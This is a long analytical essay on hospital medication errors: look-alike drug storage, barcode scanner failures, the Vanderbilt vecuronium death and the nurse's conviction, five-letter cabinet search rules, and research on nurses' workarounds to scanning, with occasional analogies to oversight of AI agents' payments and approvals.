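
Storing similar drugs together can lead to errors even when the list and the stock are both correct. During a heart procedure, a doctor asked for Lopressor, which lowers blood pressure. The nurse took Levophed, which raises it, from the next bin, and the patient then needed a higher level of care. In another case, the drawer that opened held both morphine and hydromorphone, and the nurse took the wrong one. The article attributes such mix-ups partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects to see, which can also affect the technicians who stock the drawers.

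One nurse avoided giving an overdose only because the cabinet didn't have enough vials. The order was for 1 g of calcium gluconate, about one vial, but the nurse misread the label and thought the patient needed ten. The cabinet held six, so the nurse phoned a pharmacist at home to ask for more, and the pharmacist found the mistake. A spending limit on an AI agent could work the same way, by stopping unusually large actions until somebody has looked at them, even if it can't recognise an error.

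### When the scanner confirms the wrong drug

Bedside scanning should catch many of these mistakes, but a scanner reads only the barcode. If a pharmacy technician picks the wrong product and puts the order's label on it, the barcode will match the order and the nurse will see an approval.

Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Medication Errors Occurring with the Use of Bar-Code Administration Technology* (2008) includes several such cases. A pharmacy sent a ward a bottle labelled as hydrogen peroxide, for use on a patient's face. The bottle contained magnesium citrate, a laxative, and the hydrogen peroxide label partly covered the manufacturer's. In another hospital, a syringe of the antibiotic vancomycin for a newborn was labelled with the right dose but contained the wrong concentration. It scanned correctly, but the pharmacy discovered the error and retrieved the doses.

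The article also gives national figures from MEDMARX, a US database of voluntary reports, for June to August 2006. Mislabelling was the most common cause of errors associated with barcode systems. In 65 of the 128 labelling errors, the barcode was for a different product, and in another 29 it was for the right drug but the wrong strength.

Sometimes the drug is labeled correctly but the patient's record is wrong. In one case, a doctor ordered lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug, but the pharmacy entered lamivudine, an HIV drug, and a nurse confirmed the entry. The cabinet and the scanner both accepted lamivudine because they relied on the same mistaken record, so they weren't independent checks. A doctor found the error by reading the patient's medication list.

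An AI agent could easily create the same problem. If it misreads an invoice for £4,500 as £5,400 and enters the wrong amount in the ledger, a second program that compares the payment with the ledger will find that they match. To catch the error, the second program has to compare the payment with the invoice.

Scanning also doesn't ensure that the nurse then gives the scanned drug to the scanned patient. One nurse scanned a dose of sodium bicarbonate, then picked up a syringe of morphine and injected that instead. Another scanned an antibiotic and the patient's wristband, put the drug down to answer a call bell, and about five minutes later gave it to a patient in a different room.

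In other cases the software detected the error and the nurse went ahead anyway. A pharmacy sent chlordiazepoxide, a sedative, instead of the antipsychotic chlorpromazine. The scanner showed a "wrong drug" warning, but the nurse looked at the package, thought the name was right and overrode the warning. The nurse had confused the two similar names, as the pharmacy probably had. Another nurse went into the wrong room, scanned the patient there and didn't look at the screen, which showed that it was the wrong patient. That patient received three drugs meant for someone else. Some systems gave warnings without a distinctive sound and let users dismiss them with a single keystroke.

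### Why these counts are not rates

According to the 2005 article in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, nearly 15 per cent of all medication error reports listed a cabinet as the source of the drug, and 23 per cent of those involved high-alert medications. A report can list the cabinet simply because the drug came from there, even if the error was that a nurse later gave it to the wrong patient, so the 15 per cent figure does not show how many errors cabinets cause.

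The figure also doesn't account for the share of doses that came from cabinets. If Pennsylvania's hospitals took 40 per cent of their doses from cabinets, a 15 per cent share of the error reports would suggest that those doses were safer than the rest, but if they took only 5 per cent, it would suggest that they were less safe. Even with the number of doses, the comparison would be valid only if staff reported both groups of errors equally readily.

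Similarly, the 65 cases in MEDMARX are 51 per cent of the reported labelling errors, not of scanned doses, so they show which labelling mistake people reported most often but not how often a scanner approves the wrong drug. The Pennsylvania analysts found their barcode cases partly by searching for words such as "scanned", so they could have missed reports that used other words for the same problem.

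Incident reports are better evidence that an error can happen than of how often it does, and a single good description may be enough to show that it can. By 2016, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) had received well over 100 reports of errors with drugs that paralyse the muscles, according to PSQH's *Paralyzed by Mistakes*. Nobody knew how often these errors happened, but ISMP had enough detail to advise hospitals on storing the drugs more safely. In 2017, a patient in Tennessee died after an error of this kind.

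### The death at Vanderbilt

Charlene Murphey, 75, entered Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville on 24 December 2017 with bleeding in the brain. Two days later she was alert and waiting for a PET scan. She was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her. CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), which combines a federal inspection report with the hospital's response, lists the times of the events that followed.

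The cabinet's records show an order at 2:47 pm for Versed, a brand name for the sedative midazolam. The pharmacy verified it at 2:49. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse who was helping colleagues across the neurological intensive care unit that day, went to fetch the drug from the unit's cabinet. She was also training a new nurse, according to *The Vanderbilt Case* (2022), a summary by the Florida hospital system UF Health.

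Vaught typed "VE" into the cabinet's search, but Versed didn't appear because the cabinet listed drugs by their generic names. She then used the override, which gave her access to many more drugs, and typed "VE" again. This time the list included vecuronium. She later told investigators she chose the first drug on the list. The cabinet recorded the removal at 2:59.

Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing, but does not make the patient unconscious. Hospitals use it on patients who are on a ventilator. The drug comes as a powder, so Vaught turned the vial round to read the mixing instructions on the back, and she did not check the name again.

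In radiology she looked for a barcode scanner, but the department had none. She checked Murphey's identity, told her the drug would help her relax, injected it and left for the emergency department. Nobody recorded the time of the injection. At 3:29, staff called an emergency team because Murphey's heart had stopped.

The team restarted Murphey's heart, but her brain had gone too long without oxygen. Back on the unit, another nurse showed Vaught the leftover vial and asked if it was the drug she had given. Vaught said yes, learned that it was vecuronium, and went straight to tell the doctors. Murphey died at 1:07 the next morning, after her family agreed to end life support.

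### The nurse's errors and the hospital's

Vaught had several chances to notice the wrong drug. A red box on the screen warned that overrides were for urgent orders. The vial was labeled vecuronium, and its red cap read "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". The drug was a powder, which should also have seemed odd because Versed is a liquid and she had correctly taken it out six times before, according to cabinet records reported by Court TV. She thought the hospital might have bought a substitute during a drug shortage. At a state nursing board hearing, she said she had been "complacent" and "distracted" at the cabinet, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *A Healthcare Workers Worst Fear* (2022).

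She also left Murphey without a nurse or a monitor. According to UF Health's summary, a radiology technician had promised to watch the patient, which makes her decision easier to understand. But even midazolam can slow a patient's breathing, and the drug information that CMS inspectors consulted calls for monitoring.

The hospital had made it easier to select the wrong drug and had weakened the later checks. ISMP's *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022) points out that doctors could still order Versed by name, although the brand had disappeared in 2003, while nurses could not search brand and generic names together. Typing two letters brought up vecuronium, a paralysing drug that the hospital kept in the cabinet but not in a sealed emergency kit. The hospital's policy classed vecuronium as a high-alert medication, but CMS inspectors found that the policy gave no guidance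 on monitoring patients who received such drugs.

The missing scanner probably mattered most. Once Vaught had used the override, a bedside scan would have been the only remaining automatic check of the vial against the order, and it would have warned her that there was no order for vecuronium. She could have dismissed that warning too, as nurses in Pennsylvania did with others, but it would have appeared just before she injected the drug and been specific to it.

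After the death, the hospital didn't report the error to regulators as the law required. The local medical examiner, who had not been told about the vecuronium, recorded a natural death. A hospital witness later testified that Vanderbilt had not considered a drug mix-up reportable because it did not regard it as neglect, according to NewsChannel 5's *Trial for RaDonda Vaught, former Vanderbilt nurse, continues into second day*.

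UF Health attributes the inaccurate death certificate to Vaught's failure to record the drug in the patient's notes. That seems unfair, because the hospital had the information it needed to tell the medical examiner. Vaught had told the doctors what she had given, and at 6:36 that evening one of them wrote that Murphey might have received the wrong medication.

### Two accounts of the overrides

The local prosecutor's office said the override was central to its decision to charge Vaught. Her defence was that overrides were normal. "Overriding was something we did as part of our practice every day," she told the nursing board, as quoted in KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*. She said a change to the hospital's electronic records system was causing long delays at the cabinets, and that the hospital had told nurses to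 use overrides to avoid the delays.

Other evidence supports much of this. Ethan Gulley, a former Vanderbilt nurse whom the prosecution called, testified that all the hospital's nurses had faced cabinet delays in late 2017 and could use overrides to avoid them. Vaught said Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurse's criminal case shows risks of regular health tech overrides*. ISMP gives a similar figure, almost two dozen overrides by various nurses.

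According to Advisory Board (2022), however, the hospital's medication safety officer, Terry Bosen, testified that the hospital had fixed the cabinets' 2017 technical faults weeks before Murphey's death. The same article reports testimony from Leanna Craft, a nurse educator on Vaught's unit, that overrides were common because of delays.

Both accounts could be true, since a habit of overriding can continue after the fault that started it is fixed. The federal timeline suggests that a delay did not cause this override. The pharmacy had verified the order ten minutes earlier, and UF Health says the drug was on Murphey's profile under its generic name, but Vaught was searching for the wrong name. Still, a nurse who had spent weeks finding drugs missing from the screen would naturally assume this was another delay, and a warning she saw on every routine override would not have changed her mind.

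A manager who lets staff or an AI agent skip a check during a software change should set a date for that permission to end, because fixing the software doesn't end the practice by itself.

### The conviction and the dispute over blame

The death became public only because of an anonymous tip to federal regulators in October 2018. ISMP's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* explains that CMS inspected the hospital and briefly put its Medicare payments at risk, until the hospital submitted a plan of correction. Prosecutors charged Vaught in February 2019. The state health department reopened her case, which it had earlier closed without action, and the nursing board revoked her licence in 2021.

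On 25 March 2022, a jury acquitted the nurse of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She received three years' probation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Nurse convicted in patient's death*. The state did not punish the hospital, Vanderbilt. At the trial, a state investigator read her own summary of a meeting at which health officials had concluded that Vanderbilt carried a "heavy burden of responsibility". A department lawyer had said they could not discipline the hospital unless it had been grossly negligent, as KFF Health News reported.

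The prosecution argued that Vaught was a trained nurse who had ignored one warning after another, and its expert compared her to a drunk driver. The first point has some merit, because reading the front of the vial would have prevented the death however badly the hospital had set up the cabinet, and the records system did not stop her from reading it.

ISMP rejected the comparison with drunk driving. It follows the "just culture" approach, which bases the response to an error on the person's choices, not the outcome. Under this approach, managers should console someone who makes a simple slip, coach someone who takes a risk without recognising it, and punish only someone who knowingly disregards a serious risk. On this view, taking the wrong vial was a slip, and the override was a risky choice that looked normal because colleagues made it every day. ISMP also objected that prosecutors would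 have brought no charges over the same actions if Murphey had survived.

The jury seems to have partly agreed, since it did not convict Vaught of reckless homicide, which would have required a conscious disregard of the risk. The neglect conviction fits less well with ISMP's view, because the Tennessee offence, as UF Health summarises it, requires a person to act knowingly. Showing that Vaught was not reckless also doesn't settle whether serious negligence should be a crime when it kills someone. Matthew Garvey, a nursing consultant who trained with Vaught, takes a position in between. He now plans to defend nurses in similar cases, but he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he would have fired her too.

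ISMP's more practical argument is that prosecuting errors will discourage people from reporting them. Vaught admitted the mistake the same day and described it repeatedly to investigators, and prosecutors used those admissions against her. A nurse who takes the wrong drug by override and notices in time could reasonably decide to put it back and tell nobody. If enough nurses did so, hospitals would lose the kind of near-miss report that might have prevented Murphey's death.

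This is plausible, but ISMP gave no figures on reporting before and after the case. An effect would also be difficult to detect, because a fall in reports could mean either that fewer errors occurred or that more went unreported. At Vanderbilt, fear of prosecution did not stop the nurse from speaking up at once, but the hospital failed to pass the information on. In 2024, Kentucky legislators responded to the case by unanimously passing a law that gives health workers immunity for mistakes on the job. Comparing error reports there with those in neighbouring states might provide a first test.

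Companies that use AI agents face a similar difficulty when they rely on the person who approved a bad action to report it. A complete log of the agent's actions would help because it doesn't depend on anyone coming forward, but somebody still has to recognise which actions were wrong.

### The five-letter search

Since 2019, ISMP has recommended that cabinets require at least the first five letters of a drug's name when a nurse searches by override. How much this helps depends on where two names begin to differ:

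| Names | First letter that differs | Why the pair matters |
|---|---|---|
| Versed and vecuronium | Third | The fatal mix-up at Vanderbilt |
| Diltiazem and diazepam | Third | Three mix-ups in one intensive care unit |
| Ketamine and ketorolac | Fourth | A patient needed treatment for bleeding in 2019 |
| Hydroxyzine and hydralazine | Fifth | A patient's blood pressure dropped in Pennsylvania |
| Hydroxyzine and hydroxychloroquine | Eighth | An overlap that five letters can't resolve |

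A five-letter rule would separate every pair in the table known to have led to an error. It would not prevent errors that occur because somebody has filled a drawer with the wrong drug or because two similar drugs are in the same drawer.

The ketamine case comes from KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away*. The article identified seven incidents between Vaught's arrest in 2019 and spring 2022 in which staff searched with three letters or fewer and then gave, or nearly gave, the wrong drug. In one, a few weeks after the arrest, a hospital employee confused Versed with vecuronium, as Vaught had. Hospitals don't have to report most mix-ups, so there were probably many more.

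Adoption has been slow, partly because hospitals had to opt in. Omnicell, one of the two companies that dominate the US market, added a five-letter option in a 2020 software update but left it off, so a single letter was still enough by default. The other, BD, raised its default to three letters in 2019 and added a setting for up to five in 2022. Hospitals still had to configure these settings themselves in 2024, according to ISMP's *Call to Action*. It is unclear how many have done so.

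Requiring more letters in a drug search makes it harder to find the right drug as well as the wrong one. Ballad Health, a chain of 21 hospitals, switched the feature on in 2022 and found that some staff spelled morphine with an F. So many nurses misspelled tranexamic acid, which emergency departments may need quickly to help blood clot, that the chain posted reminders of the spelling. A nurse near Atlanta spent almost 20 minutes looking for Solu-Medrol, an anti-inflammatory drug, because she had left out the hyphen. She finally took it from an old cart kept for power cuts. ISMP's *Challenges with requiring five characters during ADC drug searches via override* (2021) had advised hospitals to look for such problems before introducing the rule.

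Before a children's hospital system in the Dallas area changed its cabinets from a one-letter to a five-letter search, it had nurses practise removing drugs with the new search, according to American Nurse. They took 11 seconds on average, and 65 per cent needed no help with the spelling. Most of those who did need help preferred to ask a colleague, who might not know the spelling either, so the hospital put a list of spellings and common synonyms within reach of every cabinet. It exempted anaesthesia carts, which hold few drugs and serve a small group of specialists. The 11-second average is reassuring, but the article gives no time for the one-letter search, and the nurses were timed in a rehearsal, which is calmer than an emergency.

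Michael Cohen, ISMP's president emeritus, told KFF Health News that five letters would almost entirely eliminate this kind of mix-up, because few cabinets hold two drugs with the same first five letters. Flynn, Mieure and Myers (2024), in *Using name overlap analysis to understand medication name search safety*, were less optimistic. They generated 20,020 random lists from 2,249 drug names and calculated that a user would need from 3 to 29 letters to single out one drug, and from 3 to 10 for high-alert drugs.

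The two views conflict less than they appear to, because the longest overlap in a list may involve only one pair, such as phenobarbital and a combination product whose name starts with phenobarbital, so five letters could still remove most of the wrong choices from the screen. But the safest number of letters depends on what the cabinet contains, and ISMP now describes the five-letter rule as an interim measure. It wants software that responds to each keystroke and requires as many letters as it takes to leave a single name.

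These accounts don't measure the effect on errors. The Dallas team reported how long the search took, but not how often nurses took the wrong drug before and after the change. Cohen's prediction is based on the spelling of drug names, which is a good reason to expect fewer selection errors but doesn't show how many patients the rule has protected.

Vanderbilt chose a more targeted solution. It took vecuronium off its override list in March 2018, but kept rocuronium, another paralysing drug, because doctors might need it in an emergency. From that November, nurses looking for any paralysing drug on the override screen had to type "PARA", for "paralyzing agent", instead of the drug's name. This brought up only the hospital's four paralysing drugs, according to CMS. A nurse looking for a sedative would be very unlikely to type "PARA" by accident, and the change made no other drug harder to find.

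ISMP also recommends that cabinets require users to enter a relevant fact, such as whether the patient is on a ventilator, before releasing certain drugs. Vaught could dismiss a general warning about overrides without learning anything about the drug. If she had been asked about a ventilator, she would have had good reason to wonder why the question applied to a sedative. Similarly, a person who approves an AI agent's payments could be required to enter which delivery a payment is for before the money leaves the account. That would be hard to do without looking at the invoice, which the person could skip if they only had to click "approve".

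## What observers saw nurses do with barcode systems

Incident reports start from a mistake that somebody noticed, but observers who follow nurses on ordinary drug rounds also see what staff do when nothing seems to go wrong. On wards with barcode scanners, they often saw workarounds, which are informal ways of getting past an obstacle in the prescribed procedure. Nurses deviated at every step of that procedure, from collecting one patient's drugs at a time to recording each dose only after the patient has had it.

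### Fifteen workarounds

Later researchers have built on the list of workarounds in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008). The researchers studied a 470-bed hospital in the US Midwest and a four-hospital group on the East Coast between 2003 and 2006. Nurses may not mention a broken rule in an interview, and may avoid breaking it in front of an observer, so the researchers combined five methods. They watched nurses at work in two of the hospitals, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings about the scanners and analysed a month of computer records. They also used an exercise at the Midwestern hospital in which pharmacists, nurses, doctors and engineers mapped the whole medication process and listed 202 ways it could fail, 92 of which involved the barcode system.

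Of the 15 types of workaround found, seven involve skipping a step. A nurse might give a drug without scanning it, or scan it without reading the label and rely on the alarm to catch any mistake. A nurse who doesn't read the label can't spot the wrong product behind a correct barcode, such as the laxative that a Pennsylvania pharmacy labelled as hydrogen peroxide.

In one type of workaround, the nurse does the steps out of order and records a dose as given before the patient has taken it. The software prompts for this record right after the scan, when the nurse may still have to crush a tablet or assemble an infusion. Some computer carts were also too big for the patients' rooms, so nurses scanned and recorded the drugs in the corridor. If the patient then refuses a tablet, the record shows a dose the patient never swallowed, and a doctor who reads it may conclude that the drug isn't working.

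In the other seven types, nurses add an unauthorised step or change how they carry out an existing one. In the most striking type, staff made extra copies of patients' wristband barcodes and stuck them on carts, doorframes, clipboards and the scanner, or wore them on belt rings and up their sleeves. The software looks up the orders for whichever patient's barcode it receives and approves any drug that matches them. Scanning a copy on the cart can confirm that a tablet is on Mrs Jones's list, but not that Mrs Jones is the person in the bed. The computer record looks the same as it would after a proper bedside scan.

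Nurses also scanned one packet several times instead of scanning each packet. If a dose is four 50 mg tablets, the software accepts four scans of the first packet, even though another packet may hold a different strength. Wrong vials got through at the US pharmacy for the same reason, because staff scanned one dose per batch. Some nurses muted the alarms to avoid disturbing patients, and then could not hear a warning about the wrong drug.

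### Why nurses went around the scanner

Koppel and colleagues found 31 types of cause, which they sorted into five groups:

| Group | Number of causes | Example | What a nurse might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 12 | The pharmacy sends half the ordered dose | Scan it twice, record a full dose and give the rest later |
| Technology | 11 | The cart does not fit into the room | Scan the drugs in the corridor |
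| Task | 3 | Fetching one patient's drugs at a time is slow | Carry several patients' drugs on one tray |
| Environment | 3 | The radiology department has no wireless connection | Give the drug without a scan |
| Patient | 2 | The patient is asleep | Leave the wristband unscanned |

The hospitals had created some of these obstacles themselves. On some drug packets, a label reminding nurses to scan the barcode covered the barcode. After some batteries failed, staff began charging batteries continually, which made them fail sooner, and one hospital group had to replace every battery.

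*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's wards, found much the same. Staff had to change each child's wristband on admission, and the printers often didn't work. One staff member complained, "Honestly, sometimes I feel like IT support with these bloody printers". Liquid medicines got onto the labels and made the barcodes illegible, and people borrowed the laptops for other tasks.

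In *Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice*, Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues (2021) followed 44 nurses on two wards as they gave 884 medications to 213 patients. The nurses did not scan 29 per cent of the medications and 20 per cent of the wristbands. According to Patient Safety Solutions' summary, *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021), most departures from policy resulted from poorly designed technology or from policies that got in the way of safe scanning. The other causes it lists are low laptop batteries, a system that froze, the location of the medication room and the size of the patients' drawers.

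Repairing one fault may achieve little, because most workarounds have several causes. Koppel and colleagues linked giving a drug without scanning it to 19 of the 31 causes they identified. A hospital could replace every torn label and still have scanners with flat batteries, and patients in isolation rooms where a scanner might pick up an infection and carry it out. Slow or awkward scanning procedures contributed to 14 of the 15 workarounds.

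Scanning can also disrupt work when all the equipment functions. Patterson, Cook and Render described this in *Improving patient safety by identifying side effects from introducing bar coding in medication administration* (2002), a study of VA hospitals. The software confused nurses by automatically removing some drugs from their screens. Under pressure, nurses gave priority to the tasks that the system monitored. Nurses and doctors also coordinated less well than before. Koppel and colleagues later found that some doctors had no login or training for the barcode system, so they didn't routinely check which drugs their patients had received.

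### What the scanning records counted

In the computer records from Koppel and colleagues' study, a dose that a nurse recorded without a confirming scan is called an override, which is different from an override on a drug cabinet. In December 2005, nurses at the four East Coast hospitals recorded 307,698 medication administrations and overrode the drug scan in 31,772 of them, or 10.3 per cent. They overrode the wristband scan 4.2 per cent of the time, mostly because the wristband was missing or unreadable.

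Nurses had to give a reason for each override, but for more than three-quarters of the drug overrides (24,620), they reported only that the barcode would not scan. That could mean a smudged label, a broken scanner or a nurse who didn't try to scan it.

*Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications* (2025) suggests that some nurses did not try to scan the drugs they gave. It analysed 613,868 administrations on five wards of a London hospital group in the 16 months after scanning began. On four of the wards, the most common reason recorded for not scanning a drug was "barcode unreadable", which was also the first option on the menu of reasons. When a researcher watched nurses in eight areas of the hospital group, some of them bypassed the prompt without attempting a scan. A manager who took the recorded reasons literally might spend money on better labels when the real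 obstacle was a lack of time.

The 10.3 per cent is the rate of overrides, not of workarounds. It includes cases where nurses had no readable barcode and used the override as the hospital intended. It leaves out copied wristbands and packets scanned four times, because the software recorded these as normal scans. A hospital could therefore reduce its override rate by handing out more wristband copies, which would make its patients less safe.

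A company that requires staff to approve an AI agent's actions would have the same difficulty with its approval log. An employee who approves an invoice without reading it leaves the same entry as one who reads it first. To find out how many employees read the invoices, the company would have to watch some of them work, or add a few invoices with known mistakes and count how many are approved.

The records also contain evidence that scanning catches many mistakes when nurses don't work around it. Over a year at the same four hospitals, nurses apparently changed course after 23,828 mismatch alerts, nearly four for every 1,000 scans. They might have noticed some of these mistakes anyway, but the figure is consistent with the lower error rates that Poon and colleagues observed on units with bedside scanning.

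### How often workarounds and errors occur together

Koppel and colleagues listed the errors that each workaround could lead to, but did not count any errors. Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018) counted both workarounds and errors in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*. Between 2014 and 2016, three pharmacy students accompanied nurses on drug rounds in four Dutch hospitals and recorded 5,793 administrations to 1,230 patients. The nurses knew somebody was watching but not why. The observers introduced themselves as monitoring the ward's medication distribution system, according to the study's protocol (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2017, *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*).

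When planning the study, the researchers assumed that 8 per cent of administrations would involve a workaround. The observers found workarounds in about two-thirds (66 per cent in the 2018 abstract, 62.7 per cent in a later paper on the same administrations). In 36 per cent of these cases the nurse did not follow the procedure at all, typically scanning nothing. In 28 per cent the problem was identifying the patient, typically because there was no wristband to scan.

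These figures depend on each ward's rules, because the observers counted any departure from the local procedure as a workaround. Some of the hospitals officially attached short-stay surgical patients' wristbands to the medication cart. One hospital told nurses to leave a sleeping patient's drugs at the bedside, record them as given and check at two in the morning. Koppel and colleagues would have listed both practices as workarounds, but a Dutch nurse who followed these instructions was complying with local procedure. The two-thirds figure therefore measures how often nurses broke the rules, and only indirectly how often they took a risk.

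Errors were more common when there was a workaround (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95 per cent confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). The odds of an error are the number of doses with an error divided by the number without, and these odds were about three times as high with a workaround. If 5 in 100 doses went wrong without a workaround, this ratio would mean about 14 in 100 with a workaround, nearly three times as many. If 20 in 100 went wrong without a workaround, it would mean about 43 in 100 with a workaround, just over twice as many. The researchers used a statistical model to adjust for other differences between the two sets of doses, such as the time of day.

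The observers had instructions to step in if they saw a potentially dangerous error, and they never had to. This suggests that few of the errors posed an obvious and immediate threat, though the observers were students and could have missed a dangerous one.

### Do workarounds cause the errors?

The odds ratio alone doesn't show whether skipping scans causes errors. A nurse with too many patients may both skip scans and forget doses, so the two would occur together even if skipping a scan did no harm.

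Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, used the same observations to find out when nurses used workarounds. Staffing was the strongest factor. With six or more patients per nurse, 85 per cent of administrations involved a workaround, compared with 45 per cent when there were five or fewer. The adjusted odds ratio for workarounds, not errors, was 5.61. This figure can mislead readers about the size of the difference, since 85 per cent is less than twice 45 per cent.

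Staffing could therefore explain some of the link between workarounds and errors. The 2017 protocol planned to adjust for hospital, type of ward, day, time of the round, type of drug, route and number of drugs per patient, but not for the number of patients per nurse.

The counts in the 2020 paper allow a rough test of how much staffing could explain the association between workarounds and errors. Nurses with six or more patients used more workarounds. If they also made errors in 15 per cent of doses, while other nurses made them in 5 per cent, doses with a workaround would have a higher error rate even if workarounds were harmless, about 11 per cent against 7. That gives an odds ratio of about 1.7, well below the reported 3.06. If the busier nurses made errors ten times as often, in 30 per cent of doses against 3 per cent, the odds ratio would still reach only about 2.8. Staffing, measured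 this way, probably explains part of the association but almost certainly not all of it.

The number of patients per nurse is a crude measure of workload. A nurse with five very sick patients may be busier than one with seven who are waiting to go home, and interruptions don't appear in the figures. It is also uncertain whether staffing drove the workarounds. The four hospitals averaged four, five, six and seven patients per nurse, and each had its own software and rules. The statistical model allowed for differences between wards but did not include the hospital as a factor, so some of the apparent effect of staffing may come from the software and rules at the two hospitals with fewer nurses per patient.

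Other results in the 2020 paper give mixed support to the idea that workload causes workarounds. Nurses used workarounds in 94 per cent of administrations on the late evening round, compared with 54 per cent in the morning, which the paper attributes to busier parts of the day. But the number of drugs per patient made no difference. The paper describes Sunday as relatively quiet, and its adjusted figures show fewer workarounds then than on Mondays, Wednesdays or Saturdays. In the unadjusted counts, Sunday had the highest share of any day, at 70 per cent.

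The types of error also raise doubt about whether workarounds caused them. Omitted doses made up 78 per cent of the errors, drugs that nobody had ordered 8 per cent and wrong doses 6 per cent. A scanner is least able to prevent omissions, which barely fell in Valenciennes either. A workaround could still lead to an omission, for instance if a nurse works from memory and doesn't open the record that shows another dose is due. But an omitted dose also goes unscanned, and if the observers counted that as a workaround, their method of counting would have produced some of the association.

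Some workarounds probably cause errors, because a nurse who scans a copied wristband loses the automatic check on the patient's identity. The odds ratio of 3.06 is much weaker evidence about how many errors they cause. To measure that, researchers would need a separate result for wrong drugs, wrong doses and wrong patients, adjusted for the number of patients per nurse.

### Violations or repairs

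*Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 11 qualitative studies from six countries. Eight of the studies reported workarounds. According to the review, managers often see workarounds as unsafe behaviour by staff who ignore the rules, while nurses often defend them as a way to help the patient, save time or cope with unrealistic demands. Counting studies can't show which view is right, partly because one of the 11 is the paper by Koppel and colleagues, which supplied many of the examples.

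A good deal of evidence supports the managers' view. A scan protects the patient only if the nurse performs it, and errors were more common in the Dutch hospitals when nurses did not follow the procedure. Outpatient Surgery's *Ideas That Work* (2024) reports that ECRI, a nonprofit patient safety group, included workarounds with barcode systems among its top ten safety concerns for 2024. Nurses who trust their own judgement can also be wrong. In *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions*, observers saw several nurses correct prescriptions they thought were faulty and give the drugs without first getting the orders changed. One of them was mistaken, because the prescription, an unusual one for piperacillin-tazobactam, was right as written.

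However, the same infusion study supports the nurses' view, because in the other cases the prescription was inaccurate and following it would have given the patient the wrong treatment. Some nurses also gave fluids that nobody had yet prescribed because no doctor was available. The long list of causes in Koppel and colleagues' study also supports the nurses' view, since a nurse can't scan a barcode that has dissolved in cough syrup and the patient still needs the medicine.

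In the Dutch study, nurses with more than two years' experience used workarounds about as often as newer ones. This suggests that inexperience was not the main cause and that more basic training would not solve the problem. Bad habits could still have contributed, since experienced staff have had more time to acquire them.

Nurses' responses to alerts also suggest that they exercise some judgement. On four of the wards in the London scanning study, nurses changed their action after 82 per cent of alerts about the wrong patient's wristband, but after only 27 per cent of alerts about an expired or discontinued order. Many alerts didn't indicate an error. For example, the software could issue an alert when a nurse used two 2.5 mg tablets for a 5 mg dose. Nobody checked whether the nurses had ignored the right alerts, so the difference shows only that they acted on some types of alert more often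 than others.

Koppel and colleagues take a position between the two views. They found no malicious workarounds and thought that a workaround could be beneficial, neutral or dangerous. Niazkhani, Pirnejad and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about electronic ordering systems in *Evaluating the medication process in the context of CPOE use* (2011). This is sensible but doesn't much help a ward manager decide which workarounds to stop.

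According to Lichtner and Dowding's *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration* (2022), a workaround leaves the protection intact as long as it keeps all four parts of the safety check. The nurse confirms that the barcode belongs to this patient, uses it to open the patient's record, scans the drug against that record, and finishes with one patient before starting on the next.

A confused patient may pull off a wristband and leave it on the table. If a nurse asks for the patient's name and date of birth, compares the answers with the band and then scans it, the nurse has broken the rule that patients must wear their wristbands but has still completed the identity check, as long as the patient's answers are reliable. A confused patient's answers may not be. If the nurse scans a copy on the cart without asking, the log will contain the same entry, but the nurse won't have confirmed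 who is in the bed.

By this test, the Dutch figures combine harmless workarounds with dangerous ones. Some nurses whose patients had no wristband presumably confirmed the name another way. The odds ratio of about three is an average, so some workarounds could add no risk and others could add much more than the average.

Like the scanner, the test doesn't cover mistakes in the order itself, such as a prescription a doctor enters in the wrong patient's record. Lichtner and Dowding cite a nurse who described seeing an order for a heart drug and knowing it couldn't be for her patient. They worry that nurses who trust the scanner will stop questioning orders this way. Their paper is conceptual and has no data on how often nurses catch wrong orders or reject correct ones.

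Wards with similar obstacles scan at very different rates, so bad design cannot be the whole explanation. *Understanding the facilitators and barriers to barcode medication administration by nursing staff* (Grailey, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) compared clinically similar wards in a London hospital. According to the US government's summary of the study, nurses reported the same barriers where scanning was common as where it was rare, which suggests that team culture made the difference. In the other London study, two neurology and neurosurgery wards gave similar numbers of drugs a day, but one scanned 44 per cent of them and the other 7 per cent.

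Nurses start using workarounds because of faulty equipment and awkward rules. Whether a workaround becomes normal on a ward seems to depend more on colleagues and managers.

### Attempts to reduce workarounds

The neurology ward that scanned 44 per cent of its drugs is the best example of improvement. When scanning began in 2019, its staff scanned fewer than 20 per cent of drugs. A senior nurse then started a campaign, with the slogan "we scan because we can", to monitor scanning, give the team regular feedback and recognise the nurses with the highest rates. Senior nurses also asked the team what was wrong with the system and tried to get the problems fixed. By July 2020 the ward scanned over 55 per cent of drugs, and wristband scans had risen from 30 to 75 per cent. Scanning declined on the other four wards. On the busiest, an acute medical unit, it fell from around 25 per cent to around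 5 per cent.

This was one ward that chose to run a campaign, so its nurses may have been unusually willing to change. The pandemic also began during the study and disrupted the wards in different ways. Still, chance or Covid seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, because scanning was falling on the other wards.

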